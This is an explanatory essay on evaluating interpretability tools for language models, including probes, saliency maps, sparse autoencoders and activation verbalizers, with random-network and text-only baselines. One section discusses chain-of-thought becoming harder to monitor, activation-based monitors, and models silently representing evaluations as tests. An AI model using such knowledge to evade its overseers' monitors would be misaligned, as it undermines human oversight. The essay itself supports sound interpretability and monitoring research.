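# Why interpretability tools for language models are hard to evaluate

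## What interpretability tools read, and why their answers are hard to check

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's aim as finding out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Much interpretability work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of building tools. An interpretability tool takes numbers that the model computes while processing a text and turns them into something a person can understand, such as a label or a paragraph of English.

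Researchers now have many such tools but few good ways to tell whether they work. Suppose a model processes a sentence about a woman named Alice, and a tool indicates that the model represents her as Portuguese. Even if Alice is Portuguese, the model may not have represented her that way. Much of the trouble with benchmarks in this field comes from treating facts about the person or thing described in a text as evidence of what the model represents.

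### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model given the sentence "Alice Tavares grew up in Lisbon and moved to Leeds for work" first cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly released Meta model that researchers often use for such experiments, each list holds 4,096 numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, each with two parts. An attention step moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the numbers at "moved" come to reflect who is moving. A feed-forward step works on each position separately, and researchers often credit it with recalling facts, such as which country a city is in. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token that might come next.

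A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes another list and adds the two together, number by number. The running sum that builds up in this way, one for each token position, is the residual stream. The value of that sum at one layer and one position is an activation. Write h(ℓ, i) for the activation at layer ℓ and position i, and u(ℓ, i) for what the layer contributes there. Then:

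h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ − 1, i) + u(ℓ, i)

The contribution u(ℓ, i) depends on the previous layer's activations at position i and at every earlier position. The sum starts from the token's list. Later layers can cancel parts of that list, but much of the information about the input text tends to persist through many layers.

An activation from the middle of the stack therefore mixes traces of the word at that position and the words before it with whatever the model has worked out from them so far, perhaps that someone who grew up in Lisbon probably comes from Portugal. A result that the model computes between reading the input and giving its output is called an intermediate. Nothing in the numbers marks which part comes from the text and which part is an intermediate. The Alice sentence is about fifteen tokens long, so Llama produces nearly 500 activations for it, or about two million unlabeled numbers.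 Reading an activation means making a claim about what its numbers represent, such as that the model represents Portugal at layer 20, at the word "work".

### The tools

A saliency map scores each input word (or, for an image, each pixel) by how much a small change to it would alter the output. For example, it might highlight "Lisbon" when the model calls Alice Portuguese.

To build a linear probe, researchers collect a network's internal activations from many sentences, label each with a fact such as the nationality of the person mentioned, and fit a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in each activation to predict the label. Barez and colleagues write that probing was at its height from 2016 to 2019, when researchers used it to find many kinds of information in activations. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information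 in a network.

The logit lens takes the model's last step, which normally converts the final layer's output into a probability for each token, and applies it to an activation from halfway through the model. If "Portugal" ranks among the most probable tokens, the researcher has some reason to think that the model already represents it at that point. A newer, related method, the Jacobian lens, uses averages of how small changes at one layer carry through the rest of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably identifies the intermediates a model uses in its reasoning.

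A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in activation space. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts in which it is most active. One feature might respond to Portuguese places, another to southern Europe, and another to something hard to name.

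Circuit methods try to identify which parts of the network compute "Portugal" from "Lisbon", and how those parts are connected. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by causal intervention, in which they change an activation and check whether the model's output changes as it should if the circuit is correct.

Verbalizers remove much of the work of interpretation. A verbalizer is a language model that receives activations from the target model (the model under study) in a slot where words would normally go. The user can add a question, such as "Which country is Alice from?", and the verbalizer replies in plain English. Some verbalizers are ordinary models with no extra training. Activation oracles are further trained on free-form questions about activations. In a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer is trained alongside a second model, which is trained to reconstruct the activation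 from the verbalizer's text.

A verbalizer is convenient, but it contains a great deal of information about Portuguese surnames and Lisbon, so it can produce a fluent answer whether or not the activation supports one. A linear probe is a row of weights and contains only the information about Portuguese surnames that its training examples put there.

### The ground-truth gap

An interpretability tool's answers are hard to check because no one can read activations directly. A reader who doubts a translation from Portuguese can ask another Portuguese speaker to check it against the original, but every statement about what an activation contains comes from a tool of the kind being evaluated.

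Ground truth is an independently known correct answer that an output can be scored against. Researchers mostly lack it for the contents of activations, as the tools' developers acknowledge. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a verbalizer for its Claude models, states that "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate". The accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), calls a model's underlying beliefs "unobservable".

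Many benchmarks work around this gap by using a fact about the world or the text as the answer key. For the Alice sentence, the key would be "Portugal", because Lisbon is in Portugal. Suppose the target model gives too much weight to "Leeds" and represents Alice as British. A tool that reads the activation faithfully will output "Britain" and be marked wrong, while a tool that ignores the activation and outputs "Portugal" will be marked right. The benchmark measures whether the tool's answer is true of Alice, which matches whether it is true of the model only when the model represents Alice correctly.

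The gap also affects training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that supervised training, where a verbalizer learns from questions with known answers, works only on activations whose contents researchers can establish beforehand. In practice the answers usually come from the text the target model was processing, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), so the verbalizer gets a lot of practice at reporting text.

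### Three sources of a correct answer

Suppose the verbalizer receives the activation at the word "work" and the question about Alice's country, and outputs "Portugal". How did it produce that answer?

The answer may come from the target model's own state. In that case, the target combined "grew up" with "Lisbon", computed Portugal as an intermediate result, and kept it in the residual stream, where the verbalizer read it. Users of the tool hope this is what happened.

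The verbalizer's answer may also come from the input text. The activation still carries traces of the sentence, so the verbalizer can recover "grew up in Lisbon" and infer the country as any reader would. The target model may not have computed a country at all, since it doesn't need one to predict the word after "moved to Leeds for". Recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that text is called text inversion. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, count it among the main reasons why activation oracles are hard to evaluate, because a tool that only inverts text can score as well as one that reads the model's state. They also suspect that a widely used training set for verbalizers encourages text inversion, since many of its questions are about details of the user's prompt rather than the model's reasoning.

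The answer may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Tavares is a common surname in Portugal, so a verbalizer that recovers only the name can make a decent guess. That guess is right for this Alice but would be wrong for an Alice Tavares from Brazil.

Verbalizers often combine text inversion with their own knowledge. A verbalizer might recover "Lisbon" from the activations, then use its own knowledge of geography to answer "Portugal". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, is the source of the Alice example. The researchers hope that Alice's country is in the target's activations and that the verbalizer reports it. They worry that the verbalizer gets only the input text from the activations and supplies the country from what it knows about Alice. The answer is the same in both cases, so a score that counts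 correct answers cannot distinguish them.

Li and colleagues showed that text inversion is possible in practice by training a separate model solely to reconstruct the input from activations. Given the activations at every position in a layer, it recovered the text with high fidelity, though it did less well with a single activation. A tool that receives more of the target model's state therefore has more information to use, but also a better chance of passing a test by recovering only the prompt.

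A verbalizer that fills gaps from its own knowledge will sometimes produce a plausible but false statement, called a confabulation. In one of Anthropic's examples, the verbalizer's description of a short rhyme about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Anyone with the text can catch that error, but the same verbalizer also makes claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked this way. Reading the Alice sentence is enough to refute a claim that it mentions Porto, but not a claim that the model is considering whether Alice is homesick. Counting the checkable errors gives some idea of how far to trust the other claims, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes a standard framework for such evaluations. But a tool could be accurate about the text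 and inaccurate about the model's reasoning, or the reverse, so the error rate for one may not apply to the other.

An answer that only the target model's state could supply would rule out the shortcuts. Li and colleagues use the term privileged information for what one can learn by inspecting a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. "Portugal" is not privileged in the Lisbon sentence. Even if a verbalizer read it faithfully from the target's state, the answer would not show that it had done so, because anyone with the sentence could have given the same answer.

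If the sentence is instead "Alice Tavares caught the early train", and only the target model has learned from its training data that this Alice comes from Norway, the text doesn't help and the surname suggests the wrong country. A verbalizer that outputs "Norway" has very probably found it in the activation. A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence that the tool reads activations than it was in the previous example, even if the tool is exactly the same. One could still ask the target model directly, so the strictest cases concern things that a model does not reveal when asked.

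### Why developers need an answer now

For some years, developers who wanted to know how a model had reached a decision could read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The chain of thought is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which sets out the Anthropic interpretability team's plans as of December 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Anthropic team has responded by moving towards methods that inspect activations directly. Lindsey writes that improving, testing and deploying monitors built on these methods has become more urgent, although he does not yet consider the current ones reliable enough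 to be a primary line of defence.

Developers would want such a monitor to catch what the transcript leaves out. If it relies on a verbalizer that works by text inversion, it can only provide information that a reader could have found in the transcript, so it will miss those cases.

Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where a model represents its situation as a test without saying so, shows how hard it is to rule this out. Anthropic's verbalizer indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that developers use to measure ability, but on less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate fell when they rewrote test inputs to look more realistic. They conclude that the tool can detect suspicions the model does not state.

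They may be right, and they support their other case studies with independent methods, including causal interventions. But this pattern could also arise because test transcripts look like tests. A verbalizer that recovered the transcript and classified it using its own knowledge would also flag benchmark problems more often than real conversations, and would flag those problems less often after they were made more realistic. In each of these comparisons, the text changed along with the model's interpretation of it. A cleaner comparison would keep the text fixed and change the network.

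## Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders tested on random networks

Researchers have run comparisons of this kind since at least 2018, on tools much simpler than verbalizers. They replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and run the tool again on the same inputs. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the tool's output still looks convincing, whatever makes it convincing does not come from training.

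### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. In one test, they used Inception v3, a widely used classifier. They computed a saliency map for the trained network, gave the layer nearest the output random weights, and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next block down, and so on for 17 steps, until no learned weights remained. At each step they compared the new map with the original by eye and by rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree when ranking pixels by importance.

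The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel affects the output. This map changed as random weights replaced the learned ones, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map that uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM showed no change. Guided Backprop also computes a gradient by working backwards from the output, but it sets negative values to zero along the way. Its map of the junco looked much the same even when the network could no longer recognise anything.

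With integrated gradients, another popular method, the bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. This is because the method multiplies a gradient by the pixel values, so the bird shows through even when the gradient is noise. But when Adebayo and colleagues took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

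Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image filter that uses no neural network, and its output looked strikingly like the maps that had failed. They explained the resemblance using a single-layer toy network, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units are active in the small patch around it. Every patch in a uniform region has the same pattern of active units, but the pattern differs at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random. They also cite a theoretical analysis which found that Guided Backprop partly recovers the input image, the same shortcut as text inversion but with images instead of prompts.

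*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied to *Sanity Checks* by showing that the test's outcome depends on the images used. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and the network was trained to classify only one of them. Guided Backprop highlighted the object being classified, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random one. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be sensitive to the network on other tasks.

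### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples, so unlike a saliency map, it may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem using part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer. A linear probe on the activations of ELMo's first layer got 97.2% of the tags right. But many English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that recovers the word from the activation can memorise a tag for it and do well, even if ELMo has represented no grammar.

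To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, every "cat" in the corpus counted as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They then defined:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

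The linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. This more powerful probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

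Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained network. It started from ELMo's vectors for individual words but passed them through layers with random weights.

| Activations from | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | multilayer perceptron | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
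| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on a network with random weights, but their selectivity is almost 11 points higher. Hewitt and Liang take this as evidence that probes on the trained layer rely less on the identity of the word and more on something ELMo learned. They also found that shrinking an over-powerful probe partly fixes it. Cutting the perceptron's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

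Selectivity also has a weakness, because it assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

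Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a written chain of thought will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so that position can't help tell those activations apart. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is chance.

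### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually has too many features to label by hand, so researchers automate the job. A language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "terms for economic growth". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

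In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights. As another control, they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random noise for every token, so a repeated word had a different starting vector each time.

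In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and randomised networks overlap, while the noise control stays close to chance. The curves are further apart in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Validating the score on a small model could therefore mislead a developer about a large one.

Individual features suggest what went wrong. One feature from a fully randomised network was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It was automatically described as a set of nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A random network still gives each token the same starting vector wherever it appears, and random layers scramble that vector without erasing it, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "Stark" in a network that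 has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, but the failure of the noise control fits this account, in which much of the score reflects the input text.

The number of different tokens a feature responds to did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these broad features still have accurate descriptions. In random models, most features respond to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is no evidence that a sparse autoencoder found something the model learned. Given this difference, they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

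In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a single feature can pick out a concept such as a profession. On causal editing, they scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones, at 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers change feature values to alter one fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, without disturbing what else it outputs about Paris.

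The editing result is weaker than it looks because it comes from the version whose directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a turn of up to about 37 degrees and leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With fully frozen directions, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. This caveat doesn't apply to the concept test, where fully random directions matched the trained autoencoder's score of 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any given concept by chance.

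### Synthetic data with known features

Random baselines show that a score can be high for the wrong reason, but they don't measure how many real features an autoencoder has found. To measure that, researchers generate artificial activations from features they chose. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with some features far more common than others. Four leading autoencoder designs all reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

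In these simple data, features occurred independently of one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark with correlated, hierarchical features and found the same disconnect. One design, the matching pursuit autoencoder, improved its reconstructions by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) then checked the scores in SAEBench, the field's standard test suite, using both synthetic data and real language models. Two scores failed, both of which measure the effects of deleting selected features. For autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, both scores got worse at some settings as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. On the synthetic data, one of the two tended to rank worse autoencoders above better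 ones at some settings. The most reliable score came from a concept-detection test that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Auto-interpretability, the score that Heap and colleagues had questioned, barely changed when Chanin repeated it with different random seeds on an autoencoder for a real model. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin could not check this one against known features, because synthetic features have no English meaning for a language model to describe. Synthetic activations also involve no computation, unlike networks that researchers build to run a known algorithm.

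### The dead salmon argument

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods that were common at the time. Regions of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for the false positives that this produces.

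*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and should adopt a similar remedy. Researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null hypothesis, in this case that a random network would have yielded an equally good one. The procedure is to run the whole analysis on the real network and record a score T, then repeat it on B randomised copies. The p-value is:

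p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so a basic version of the test takes little compute. The paper applies it to linear probes on BERT, an early transformer, with 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but their results on BERT were not significantly different from those on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The vectors for the place names, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Probes on the later layers of the trained model did better than probes on random models, but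 by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

In response to those who expect better methods to solve the problem, the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. Others would judge a tool only by its practical usefulness, but the paper argues that a usefulness benchmark without a null test can also produce dead salmons.

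A more serious difficulty is that the analogy is imperfect, because a random network's activations contain a good deal about the text, while a dead salmon's brain contains nothing about the photographs. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that an autoencoder might be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs. A tool that finds "Stark" in a random network has found something real, but it is a mistake to credit that to training. The paper acknowledges this when it warns that BERT's other layers may well contain parts of speech. The null test measures how much the trained network adds to what a random one already contains.

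The paper calls null tests "a low bar". A more serious problem, it argues, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Suppose a network copies its input to two internal units and switches its output on if either unit is on. Disabling one unit changes nothing, so an explanation that mentions only the first unit predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only the second. Forcing each unit on in turn shows that both matter, but in a large network researchers may not know which interventions to try.

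### What a random network can rule out

When a tool's output collapses on a random network, the researcher learns that the output depends on what the real network learned, but not whether it is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' test to a new kind of saliency map, finds that the maps change a great deal, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a map that highlighted the least important pixels would change just as much, and as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out, nobody knows what the correct map is. Similarly, the output of a probe trained with the labels "Portuguese" and "British" swapped would depend on the network's training and still always give Alice the wrong nationality.

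Verbalizers can pass the test even more easily. A verbalizer that works by text inversion has learned to recover words from the activations of one trained network, and the way that network encodes words is itself a product of training. Randomizing the weights changes the encoding, so the verbalizer produces nonsense and passes the test, even though it only ever reported the prompt. A fairer test would train a second verbalizer on the random network's activations, just as Heap and colleagues trained new autoencoders. If the second verbalizer answered as many questions correctly as the first, the questions did not require anything the target model had learned. Giving a language model only the prompt, without the activations, would check the same thing with less compute.

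## Fact questions that can be answered from the prompt alone

Li and colleagues ran this text-only check on two verbalizers, Patchscopes and LIT, using benchmarks where earlier papers had reported good results. The questions are about ordinary facts, such as which country a dish comes from or which sport an athlete plays.

### How Patchscopes and LIT work

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) read an activation by moving it into a different text. They run a model on a source text that mentions, say, the United States, and save one layer's activation at the word "States". Then they run the model on a second text, "The largest city in x". At a chosen layer, they replace the activation at "x" with the saved one, and the remaining layers run as usual. They count the answer as correct if the model's next 20 tokens include "New York City".

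Only that one activation is carried over from the source text, so the model has to get "United States" from it. "New York City" could instead come from the layers after the overwrite, which have plenty of information about American cities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the activation stored it.

Their fact experiment can't rule this out. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, only on facts that it could already complete from an ordinary prompt, so a text-only baseline would have done very well. They compared Patchscopes with a linear probe instead. Patchscopes did significantly better on six of 12 tasks, getting 51% of currencies right against the probe's 18%, and 48% of chief executives against 5%. But GPT-J could already produce the names of the chief executives, whereas a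 probe can only name those in its training examples, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples in total.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the verbalizer. Its method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), starts with control prompts, which give the target model, for example, a persona or a goal. A commercial language model writes these prompts, along with questions and answers about them. The researchers run the target model on each prompt, save its layer-15 activations, insert them at the verbalizer's first layer, and fine-tune the verbalizer to produce the answers. The training set has 16,732 examples. Barez and colleagues write that this training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, which inserts activations at a place where the model never received them in training, but that it is unclear how well the learned mapping generalises.

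LIT uses activations from every position in the text, so it has access to much more of the prompt than Patchscopes does. Pan and colleagues masked some activations during training to stop the verbalizer from just reading the control prompt. But they reported no text-only baseline for fact questions. They took good scores as evidence that the verbalizer was not hallucinating, though it could have supplied the correct facts itself.

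### The text-only baseline

Li and colleagues ran six of these fact tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, a similarly sized model from Mistral. In the main comparison, each model served as both target and verbalizer. One source text is the fragment "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the question asks which country the dish comes from. LIT and Patchscopes get the question and the activations. The text-only baseline, which is the same model with no extra training, gets the question and the fragment. An answer is correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens.

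These are the accuracies for Llama:

| Question | Number of questions | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Country a dish comes from | 36 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
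| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average of the six tasks | | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On Ministral, the averages are 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for the text-only baseline. Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks do not require privileged information.

Although LIT and the baseline tie on average on Llama, LIT is significantly better on both athlete tasks, which make up two-thirds of the questions. The average gives the 36 questions about dishes as much weight as the 1,344 about positions. If every question counted equally, LIT would lead by about 0.71 to 0.66 on Llama, but the baseline would still lead on Ministral, by about 0.69 to 0.66. LIT may be getting extra information about athletes from Llama's activations, but the evidence is weak.

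The Patchscopes scores are less reliable. For each source layer, Li and colleagues tried inserting the activation at each of Llama's 32 layers, and they marked the question correct if any of the 32 attempts contained the answer. With a single attempt, from layer 15 into the first layer, the average is only about 0.10. The average also rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when they ran the attempts one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, so the scores are a poor basis for fine comparisons. In the sequential run, the score on athletes' sports reached 0.86, well above the text-only baseline.

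Llama's activations may still contain the answers. The text-only baseline is the same network as the target model, and it processes the fragment before the question, so it computes much the same activations before it answers. It may output "Spain" because its middle layers represent Spain.

### Recovering the prompt and answering from it

A verbalizer receives no text, so text inversion can explain its scores only if the verbalizer can recover enough of the prompt from the activations, and sometimes it can't. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy was 0.20 or lower on every task, although Ministral can answer most of these questions from the text. For the paella fragment, LIT answered "Japan". Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

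They split the process into separate steps to find out how well inversion could work when the two models match. For the inverter, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama to recover text from layer-15 activations. The training data were 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, and included none of the fact questions. They then ran the inverter on activations from the fact prompts and gave Llama the recovered text and the question, without any activations.

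With activations from every position, the recovered text was almost perfect. It scored 95 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, which runs from 0 to 100. The phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back with only a capital letter changed. The answers were correct about as often as LIT's:

| Question | LIT, layer 15 | Recovered text, ordinary Llama | Recovered text, fine-tuned Llama |
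|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Country a dish comes from | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Company behind a product | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The fine-tuned Llama in the last column was trained on LIT's questions and answers, with text in place of activations. Ordinary Llama did better on most tasks. Its scores are within 0.01 of those it gets from the original text, so going through the activations barely changed them.

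LIT scores higher than inversion on the two athlete tasks, by 0.10 and 0.07, although Li and colleagues write that inversion "always outperforms" verbalization when both use a single layer. They point out that the 20-token limit favours LIT, which was trained to answer briefly, while ordinary Llama may reach the limit before giving the answer. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned Llama was also trained on brief answers and scored only 0.39 on athletes' sports. Perhaps Llama's activations already encode the sport by layer 15, and LIT extracts it more reliably than a reader can infer it from the recovered text, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

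The text recovered from a single activation was much worse, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. Answers based on it still scored higher than Patchscopes on currencies (0.44 against 0.31) and companies (0.39 against 0.32), and about the same on dishes. They scored much lower on positions (0.21 against 0.41), sports (0.49 against 0.73) and constellations (0.05 against 0.28), although Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question.

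Errors in the recovered texts complicate the result. In one example, the inverter replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium, which is also a soccer ground. Llama may have inferred the sport rather than just copied it from the text. If so, an answer based on the recovered text would depend partly on the target model's own processing. Li and colleagues consider such leakage unlikely because they trained the inverter only to reproduce the input. A second inverter, also working from a single activation, replaced the same stadium with a basketball arena.

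The experiment shows that text inversion is enough to produce most of LIT's scores on these tasks, but not that LIT works this way.

### What an activation can add to the text

Writing harder fact questions would not solve the problem, because it follows from how language models work. A model with fixed weights θ computes each activation from the text up to that position and from nothing else. Write x for that text and h for the activation, so that h = f(x; θ). Let Y be the answer to any question one might ask. In Shannon's information theory, the amount that h reveals about Y to someone who already has x is:

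I(Y; h | x) = H(h | x) − H(h | x, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0

H stands for uncertainty. Both terms are zero because the text leaves no uncertainty about the activation. Random sampling doesn't change this, because each sampled word becomes part of the text that later activations depend on.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this kind of argument against probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They proved that BERT's activations for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences produce the same activations. The activations can't hold more, because BERT computes them from the sentence, and they can't hold less, because the sentence could be recovered from them. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

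Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share the same activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger version for the kind of transformer behind today's chatbots. In these models, different prompts almost surely produce different activations even at the last position alone. The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth (real-analytic) that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights give the two prompts different last activations, so the function isn't zero for all weights. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same last activation, and they also proved that gradient descent never moves the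 weights into the zero-volume set.

The researchers also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in the six models they tested. They then built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt one token at a time. It runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, then moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. SIPIT needs the activations from every position at one layer. The theorem implies that the last activation alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

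One activation therefore determines the whole prompt, yet Li and colleagues' inverters recovered only fragments of the prompt from it. Shannon's measure doesn't distinguish between information that is present and information that a reader can extract in practice, because it is defined for a reader with unlimited computing power. The zero in the equation also depends on the reader having the model's weights. Real tools have limited computing power and often lack the weights, and an activation can help make up for either limitation.

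If a tool lacks the target model's weights, the activation can reveal facts stored in them, as in the earlier example where only the target had learned that Alice comes from Norway. Li and colleagues create such cases later in their paper by training models on invented people. In their main text-only comparison, however, the verbalizer starts with the same weights as the target, so the activation can reveal almost no stored facts that the verbalizer lacks.

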